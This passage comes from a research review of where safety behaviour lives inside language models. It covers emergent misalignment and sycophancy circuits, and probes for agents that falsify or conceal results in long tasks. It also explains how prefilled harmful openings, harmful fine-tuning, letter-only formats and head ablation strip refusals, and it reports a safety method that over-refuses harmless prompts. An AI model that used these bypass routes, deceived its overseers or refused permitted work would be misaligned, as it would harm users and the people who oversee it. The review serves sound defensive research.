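They also dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave less evil answers the further a prompt was from their training data, with distance measured in the original model's activations (an average correlation of −0.73). Models that were only told to act evil showed no such trend. This counts against a complete change of character, but a partial shift that is stronger on familiar kinds of prompt could still involve persona features.

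Two other papers look for the parts of the network involved in emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds three attention heads that contribute to misalignment in each of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Activations from these heads are partly interchangeable between the versions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies a sparse set of weights whose removal reduces emergent misalignment while largely preserving general ability. Removing these weights often also reduces misalignment learned from a different domain.

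It is less certain that the change is stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment and its reversal are highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that surface features of fine-tuning may explain some of the effect. A location found in one fine-tuned model may therefore not apply to another.

### Agreeing with a user's false claim

Sycophancy includes accepting a false statement because the user believes it. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched for MLP neurons that affect this. Their method compares a prompt that contains a false claim with one that contains a true claim, and gives each neuron the score

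I = c × Δa

where c measures how strongly the neuron's output favours "No" over "Yes" as the first word, and Δa is the change in its activation between the two prompts. A neuron with c = 0.2 whose activation rises by 3 scores 0.6. They then remove the neurons with the largest scores, positive or negative, to see whether behaviour changes.

Qwen3.5-2B was asked 30 factual questions, and its correct answers were challenged with messages such as "Are you sure?" followed by a wrong answer. The model accepted the wrong answer 11 times. Removing 20 neurons reduced this to zero. In Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons lowered the rate from 60% to 17%, so false agreement seems to be spread across more neurons in that model.

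The same neurons also help the smaller model correct false claims. On 200 prompts that began with a misconception, removing ten of these neurons cut the correction rate from 52% to zero, while doubling their activity raised it to 88%. Finding the neurons therefore doesn't mean they should be removed. Liu and colleagues conclude that they make the model second-guess a claim, which is useful when the user is wrong and harmful when the model is right.

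A simpler explanation is that removing these neurons makes the model more likely to begin with "Yes". That would explain why it keeps its answer when challenged ("Yes, I am absolutely sure") and also agrees with false claims ("Yes, that is correct"). When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the altered model began by agreeing and then named Paris. Its knowledge was intact, and the neurons may have affected the opening of its reply more than its willingness to contradict a user.

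*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) instead uses probes to locate sycophancy in attention heads, then steers along the probes' directions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these role vectors reduced a measure of sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built specifically for sycophancy in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. More than one direction can therefore control sycophancy, as with refusal.

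### A separate finding about refusal wording

In a separate experiment from the one on false agreement, Liu and colleagues applied their method to refusal. Removing 50 neurons from the last seven layers of Qwen3-4B changed the form of the answer for 80% of 520 harmful requests, but only three answers were harmful, and all three included disclaimers. Most often, a stock refusal became a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. These neurons seem to control how the model declines more than whether it declines.

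That conclusion depends on the scoring. In a smaller test with the same 50 neurons removed, the paper counts 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance, based on answers of up to 60 tokens. In studies that score refusal by stock phrases, some of the small sets of neurons reported for refusal could likewise be neurons that produce its usual wording.

### Honesty in long tasks

An agent on a long task can be dishonest by inventing a result, hiding a failure or giving a vague report. The decision to do so may come many steps before the false statement, and no standard opening words mark it. *DecepEval* (2026) tests for such behaviour in tool use, coding and long workflows, but does not examine where it arises inside the agent.

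*AgentDecept* (2026) trains probes at layer 27 of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to recognise falsification, concealment and equivocation. The training data are records of long tasks, supplemented with dialogues written by another model. The probes can show only what is readable at that layer, and they may partly have learned the style of those dialogues.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) adds the missing kind of test. It tries to predict deception from activations before the agent commits to it, then alters those activations and counts how many deceptive runs become honest and how many honest runs stay honest. Even a large effect would not show which components produce the altered representation or whether training for honesty had changed them.

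Some causal evidence comes from shorter tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests and found a feature associated with lying. Adding this feature to the original model made it more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools a question required. Adding the toxic persona feature did not have this effect, so a safeguard built around that feature could miss this kind of dishonesty.

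Toxic text, emergent misalignment and, in two small Qwen models, false agreement therefore have tested causes inside the network. Only some of these causes are confined to a few components, and the directions for misalignment don't always transfer between training sets. For concealment and equivocation in long tasks, the evidence from GLM-4.7-Flash comes only from probes, and honesty over a long task still has no well-established location.

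## Does finding a location show where to intervene?

Researchers try to locate refusal inside a model partly because they hope to intervene there, for example by strengthening the weights involved. They assume that the place where a behaviour shows up is also the place to change it. The clearest tests of this assumption use two tasks outside safety, recalling facts and writing plus and minus signs.

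### Facts located in one layer and edited in another

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Tracing adds random noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model loses the answer. In one example, the probability that the model places the Space Needle in Seattle falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

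tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that alters one MLP weight matrix, to overwrite each fact with a false one. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits should succeed more often at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

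ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But that can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little. Across several editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

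Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what many other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing finds the activations that carry a fact, but an edit only has to outweigh them, and it can do that from a different layer. So the tracing result may be correct and still be a poor guide to where to edit.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behaviour sits where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the likely site of truthfulness. Adding a simple direction at these heads made answers more truthful, and worked much less well at random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own. Training can evidently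 install a behaviour in many places, so the neurons that Zhao and colleagues trained to produce refusals may not have been special.

### The same location, very different control

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied sign errors, in which a model gets a single token wrong by writing a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse. They had five open models with 14 to 72 billion weights calculate determinants and integrals. At each layer, they converted the residual stream into token scores and recorded how much higher the sign the model wrote scored than the other sign. In all ten combinations of model and task, this difference peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70% to 100% of the errors they could analyse.

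They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most to the sign. On held-out errors where the model had written a minus, this changed 4% to 93% of the signs, depending on the model and task. The table combines the held-out errors with those used to choose the layers, except for Llama's determinants, where all the steering cases were held out.

| Model | Determinant errors that peak late | Determinant minus errors flipped | Integration minus errors flipped |
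|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Phi-4 had the most consistent location and was the hardest to steer, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before scoring the held-out cases. About 15 of its late layers push towards the written sign. At the typical determinant error, that sign's logit is 17.8 higher than the alternative's, making it about 50 million times as probable.

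The last quarter of the network is a coarse location, though, and a measure on which every model scores high can't predict much. A finer map gave some warning, since the other models relied on a handful of layers. Even where steering worked, it changed correct answers as well as mistakes. In Llama, the same subtraction broke 95% of the correct minus signs in determinants but none of the 72 correct plus signs. Subtracting a refusal direction could likewise reduce both justified and unjustified refusals.

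A site that works for steering may still be the wrong place to change the weights. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) examined agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits. In five models from different families, changing one direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of these questions into correct actions. The researchers then trained only the weights around that site. This training reliably met their criteria in Qwen2.5-3B, failed in three other models and gave mixed results in Phi-4. They wrote down a rule for predicting where it would work, then revised it, and both versions failed on new models.

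For refusal, the closest result is the freezing experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where harmful training changed other weights when the safety layers were frozen. Audio models also have layers where harmfulness is easy to detect but has little effect on refusal, as the section on speech discusses.

### When another component takes over

Ablating a single component (setting its output to zero) can fail to show that it matters if another component makes up for the loss. Suppose a model refuses when the refusal signal in its stream exceeds 2. Component A normally adds 3 to the signal. Component B, in a later layer, reads A's output and adds 3 minus that amount, so it adds nothing while A works. If only A is ablated, B adds 3 and the model still refuses.

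| Removed | A adds | B adds | Total | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Ablating A or B alone has no effect, so a ranking based on single ablations would put both among the components that have nothing to do with refusal. Ablating both eliminates the whole signal. A researcher who already suspects A can remove it first and then retest every other component, in which case B's effect rises from 0 to 3.

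Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), using GPT-2 small, an early model with a well-studied circuit. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model continue with "Mary". Removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

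Their method removes the main heads, repeats the ablation test on the remaining heads, and ranks these by how much their effect has grown. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups were responding to the loss of the main heads in particular. Researchers also repeat neuron detection in vision-language models, as the section on images describes.

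*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds self-repair in the later layers of several models, though the amount varies between attention heads. It is unclear why a model would have backups, since, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, nobody removes its layers in normal use.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that nothing switches on. They had four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict, and many later components responded to them along a straight line:

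E = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, and λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. With own = 1 and γ = −3, a component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is neutral. The component was pushing against the verdict and stopped when the signal became neutral, which makes it look like a backup. Of the 81 testable components, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those had a negative slope. Component B above also fits this description, since 3 − a is a straight line. Single ablations are misleading under either explanation, although the evidence for this one comes from a single task scored at one token.

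Joint ablation helps only if it includes enough of the components. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, removing the sign direction from one layer usually had almost no effect. On determinants in Llama, removing it from five layers at once cut the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers did. In Phi-4, averaging out 15 layers cut the lead by only 1.34 logits.

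Similarly, in Phi-4-mini, disabling Frank's gate alone hardly affected refusals, but disabling ten heads ended most of them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) also reports that no single component cleanly controls refusal in small models.

### Activations the model would never produce

An ablated component still has to output something, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, so the neutral value is 5. An ordinary false statement puts the neuron 1 below neutral, but zeroing it puts it 5 below. Instead of removing the signal, as the researcher intended, zeroing sends a "false" signal five times as strong as normal. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, that is λ = −5.

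Replacing the activation with an average, or with its value from another prompt, usually keeps the model closer to normal than zeroing it does. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), these methods delete only the information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing the connections outside a circuit left accuracy below 0.4% in models with 410 million weights or more. Replacing those connections with averages left accuracy between 14% and 68% across the models tested.

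Normal values can also form an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the new vector activates a pathway that ordinary prompts never use and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

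*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes an experiment that planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. When the researchers trained an intervention to swap "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on three kinds of planted pathway. Checking how far the altered activation was from natural ones did not expose these cases, and on this task it did worse than guessing.

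It is less clear how often this happens in models nobody has tampered with. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia, but in about 30% of those from one restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

### Prompts that make a location look better than it is

Measuring components' effects on the same prompts used to choose them exaggerates those effects. Suppose none of a model's 1,000 attention heads affects refusal, and each measured effect is random noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The largest measured effect will still be a little over 3 points. That head's measured effect will average zero on new prompts.

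Using new prompts from the same dataset solves this problem, but a probe or a direction can still rely on differences in wording between the harmful and harmless prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but they caught at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a dataset they had not been trained on.

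The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless while keeping the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In the three models they tested, the classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two datasets, most of the false alarms disappeared. The training data had let the classifiers succeed without using any representation of harm, so these results don't show that the models lack one.

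Some probes detect more than vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains probes on XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound similar. In four model families, the probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 73% for a classifier given only the text. Their advantage was smaller on a different benchmark, where they scored 67% to 84% and the classifier scored 64%.

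A better contrast set uses minimal pairs, which share every word except those that decide the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, pair a question about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home with the same question about stage money. They also track words that recur on one side and use them on the other side in later pairs, so that no single word predicts the label.

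Controlling the wording of prompts can also strengthen a claim. Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts they had used to derive their refusal directions so that each kept its topic but invited a different kind of refusal. The reasons Gemma-2-9B gave when steered mostly matched the new kind of refusal, so topic alone does not explain the differences between those directions.

### What a convincing claim needs

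The baseline should be random components that match the chosen ones in number and depth and receive the same treatment. If Wang and Veitch had trained the edits only at the heads their probes picked, they would have credited the location with an improvement that came from training. For a direction, the baseline is a random vector of the same size. In Agarwal and colleagues' main steering test, random vectors flipped the sign in one of 923 cases.

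Testing on held-out categories is stricter than testing on held-out prompts. For example, a researcher might choose components using requests about weapons and fraud, then test them on hate speech. Any cut-off needs the same check. In the XSTest study, a cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in the other benchmark.

A judge should read the full answers, because fewer refusals do not always mean more harmful answers. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures refusals and harmful answers separately in five Qwen3.5 models. Replacing some of the wording in harmful prompts lowered refusals by about 8 to 20 points but changed the share of harmful answers by less than 3. The heads that Wang and Veitch selected with probes also seemed slightly different from other heads when the model scored fixed answers, but not when it wrote its own.

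Tests of general ability show whether an intervention has damaged the model, as happened when Wei and colleagues removed the top-ranked refusal weights without sparing those needed for other tasks. The model also has to keep the behaviour where it is wanted, so Zavattari and colleagues checked that their agents still asked questions when a request was ambiguous. For refusal, the tests need to cover harmless requests that sound dangerous as well as ordinary knowledge and reasoning.

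The last control is to remove all the identified components together and compare the effect with removing random sets of the same size. If refusal survives the loss of each component alone but collapses when the whole set is removed, and removing random sets has little effect, the components probably produce refusal jointly or compensate for one another's loss. If refusal survives joint removal, as Phi-4's wrong signs largely did, the set may be incomplete, and a developer who protects only those components could leave much of the behaviour unprotected.

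## Does safety training change only the first words of an answer?

Researchers often describe safety training as "shallow", which can refer to layer depth (how far up the network an effect reaches) or token depth (how far into the answer it reaches). The phrase "shallow alignment" normally refers to token depth. A model runs through all its layers to write each token, so training could change every layer and still affect only the first word of the answer. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a refusal's opening "I" builds up between layers 11 and 25. This all happens at a single position, before the model has written anything.

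### Measuring token depth

The claim comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B one token at a time. Both models read the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of an answer, and each then gives a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

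KL(k) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P is the aligned model's probability and Q is the base model's. Suppose the only possible tokens are "I" and "Sure". At the first position, the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × log 4.5 + 0.1 × log 0.125, or about 1.15. If the aligned model gives them 0.55 and 0.45 at a later position, and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is only 0.005.

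For the shared text, Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The aligned and base models diverged much more at the first few tokens than later. This result is about harmful answers, which an aligned model rarely writes unprompted. It shows that once such an answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

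The models' behaviour is consistent with this. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. The base models could already finish a refusal once they were given the opening. A harmful opening had the opposite effect on the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers 42% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57% of the time with 40 tokens.

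### Why the later tokens hardly change

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

Suppose a model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, after that token, finishes the answer with probability 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.4. Training can bring this to zero by lowering only the first probability. The second would still be 0.8, so the model will probably finish the harmful answer if its first token ever appears.

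Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this shortcut. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, since it would be odd to begin with harmful instructions and then decline. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model itself has written, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalise.

The model also learns little from the later words of the refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, 2026) point out that a base model can already predict most of a refusal from its opening. In Labunets' formula, the gradient is close to zero when the model already assigns the next token a high probability. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model predicts every later token with near certainty, both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation barely change its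 later predictions.

Real models assign lower probabilities to later tokens than the proof assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. The gradient is still sizeable at that probability, so the proof explains why training affects the first tokens more, but not why it would have no effect on the later ones.

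### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues' first remedy is to train the model on "recovery examples", which contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further using 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at the start of the answer, and the rest of the time it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. To keep the model's other behaviour stable, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with the answers it gave before this training.

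| Test on harmful requests | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request contains text optimised to prevent refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling settings vary | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. General helpfulness, measured by win rate against a reference model, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful data could still undo the model's refusals.

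Their second remedy addresses that problem. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, and six training steps raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. They therefore designed a loss that resists change at those positions. It multiplies the usual gradient at each token by

w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original aligned model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start ρ is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. Once a token has become ten times as probable, w falls to 0.02 if β is 2, but only to 0.89 if β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

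Training on harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the standard one. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. This loss limits the output itself, and it protected refusal far better than freezing weights had. It reduced accuracy in one test, where Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% after training on maths problems, but Gemma's accuracy did not fall. The method works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers.

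*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects the tokens to protect by identity instead of position. It picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models when they answer harmful questions.

### Shallowness depends on the training

Other training methods also change later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less probable safety training makes each token of an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, log-probability fell by an average of 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. Even the baseline therefore made these tokens about 27 times less probable, while the curriculum made them about 8,000 times less probable. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence from the base model throughout answers to safety prompts and very low divergence on general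 prompts.

Lyu and colleagues argue that extending safety training deeper into the answer is still not enough, because a model tends to continue whatever it has just written, at any point in the answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples much like those of Qi and colleagues. That model gave harmful answers 9% of the time when harmful text came at the start, but 22% when it came partway through a refusal. Training on recovery from harmful text at many positions reduced the second rate to 3%, while the first was 11%.

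Recovery training also becomes less effective as the harmful part of an answer gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B on answers that already contained 500 harmful tokens. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases across four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version.

### What the model registers deep into an answer

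Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested whether a model still represents harm internally while it continues a harmful answer. They inserted the assistant header, the template tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, in the middle of an answer and trained a probe on the activations there. The probe distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. A probe at the last token the model had written did consistently worse. The header probe still caught nearly all harmful answers after 2,500 tokens.

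The probe was trained on harmful and harmless conversations from different datasets, so it could have learned to recognise the source. But it also worked on four other sets of harmful requests, and with Gemma-2-9B it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

Inserting the header also changed what the models wrote. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused in 79% to 94% of cases. After 100 harmful tokens, Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, refused more than 95% of the time, up from less than 25% without the header.

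These models could evidently still refuse deep into an answer, but they seldom did without a cue. The cue puts the model back at the start of a turn, where it learned to refuse during safety training, so the result supports the claim that refusal is tied to the opening. It doesn't show that the model had detected the harm all along, because several hundred tokens of harmful text make the harm much more obvious than the request alone does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of conversation were much harder to separate right after the request.

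Further training shows more clearly that recognising harm and refusing are separate. Fifty steps of training on ordinary instructions reduced the recovery-trained Gemma's refusals after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. The header probe on a fine-tuned Gemma still caught more than 99% of harmful cases after 1,000 steps. The information about harm survived but had almost no effect on the output. Safety training in these models is therefore shallow mainly in when recognition of harm affects the output, although the probes can't show how much of that recognition the model would use by itself. The same gap can appear before the answer starts. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer.

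When a test supplies the start of an answer, the model may also detect that it didn't write those words. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of openings that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Frontier models also often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning that the opening was not theirs. Low refusal rates in small open models may therefore make safety behaviour in frontier models seem shallower than it is.

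### Losing a refusal at the end of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first word of the answer can come thousands of tokens after the request. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from the last layer's activations whether a model would refuse, then applied it at every token of the reasoning.

In several models that often comply with harmful requests, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and are the same every time. The drop was larger in later layers. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, which are safer, showed little or no drop.

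The researchers interpret the high level as an intention to refuse. But they trained their probe only on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so it can't distinguish an intention to refuse from recognition of harm. The models may have recognised the harm throughout and never been close to refusing. Either way, the failure comes late in the generated text but at the start of the answer, which is compatible with the finding that a refusal depends on the opening.

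To find the cause, Yin, Leong and colleagues passed each attention head's output through the probe separately. A small group of heads, mostly in later layers, pushed strongly against refusal at the closing tokens. Disabling about 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, which is causal evidence that these heads matter. However, the researchers warn about self-repair and note that disabling many heads can make the output collapse. The lower attack success rate also doesn't show whether the altered models refuse more harmless requests.

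They also used the drop to choose training data, picking the 700 of 40,000 safety examples on which the predicted chance of refusal fell most. Training on these lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark from 32% to 5% in the distilled Llama-8B, and from 31% to 3% in the distilled Qwen-7B. Training on all 40,000 lowered it to 2.5% and 1%. As with the base models that learned to refuse from 50 examples, the training probably strengthened the effect of something the models already recognised. The main comparison does not include a random set of 700 examples, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

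### Answers with no room for a refusal

If refusal depends on an answer's opening words, requiring a format that excludes those words should suppress it. Multiple-choice tests do this by asking for a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. They were about as accurate on questions they refused in open form as on questions they didn't, so a high score shows that a model has the knowledge but not that it would share it.

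Requiring a letter-only answer reduced refusals more than the options themselves did. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that its answer would open with a refusal was still about 0.5 when the prompt included options but no required format. It fell to about 0.05 when the answer had to be only a letter. Llama settled on the letter between layers 15 and 18, partway through the range of layers in which a refusal normally builds up.

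The paper concludes that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, the researchers disabled the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen, the refusal did not return. Competition can't be the whole explanation even in Llama, because the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, before the model had selected a letter. At that layer, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.04 for multiple-choice questions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, and 0.11 to 0.12 for the same questions in open form.

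### Making the early decision explicit

A developer can accept that the opening matters most and put a better decision there, instead of spreading refusal through the answer. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B write two lines before every reply, one assessing what the user wants and one deciding whether to comply or refuse. They then used reinforcement learning on conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns. Because they knew which conversations were harmful, they could reward the right decision with a simple rule and didn't need a judge model.

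| Model | Version | Safe answers (average of five tests) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSB prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | two lines, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | two lines and training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | two lines, no training | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
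| Qwen3-8B | two lines and training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, a second test of over-refusal. Some of the gain in safety probably comes from refusing more prompts of every kind.

Most of the safety gain came from the decision line. In a variant that used a judge model for the reward, removing that line reduced safety much more than removing the assessment. Without the decision line, Llama did worse than the original model on attacks written by people. The difference that training made, measured by KL divergence, also peaked near the decision. It was spread over the assessment and faded during the reply.

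Ma and colleagues tested whether the decision causes the reply by overwriting the decision. When they set it to "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. When they set it to "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones. So training had changed the reply as well as the decision, even though the reward never checked the reply's content.

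This protection also fades as more harmful tokens are inserted into the reply. The researchers placed the start of a harmful reply after a decision to refuse. A handful of harmful tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama held up well at first and weakened gradually, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version. Ma and colleagues designed the method for settings where users control only their own messages, so it is not meant to protect a model whose replies someone else can edit.

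## Do images reach the refusal mechanism learned from text?

Nearly all the safety training described so far used typed requests. A vision-language model inherits the refusal mechanism of the language model it is built on, but a harmful picture may produce activations that don't trigger it. If pictures do trigger it, training the model to refuse harmful text more reliably should also help it refuse harmful pictures. Otherwise, developers have to collect harmful pictures and train on those.

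### Any picture shifts the activations

Adding a picture, whatever it shows, may move the backbone's activations away from the region where it learned to refuse. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in ShareGPT4V, all built on the language model Vicuna. The test used 1,110 harmful typed questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need for its answer. Another language model judged whether the answers were unsafe.

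LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions without an image and 61.5% with one. A blank image had almost the same effect (56.9%), so what the image showed hardly mattered. The activations at the last token also formed separate clusters for questions with and without an image.

To reverse the shift, the researchers ran each question alone, which gave the activation h_t, and again with a meaningless image, which gave h_c. They added the difference to h_o, the activation for the question with its actual picture:

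h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

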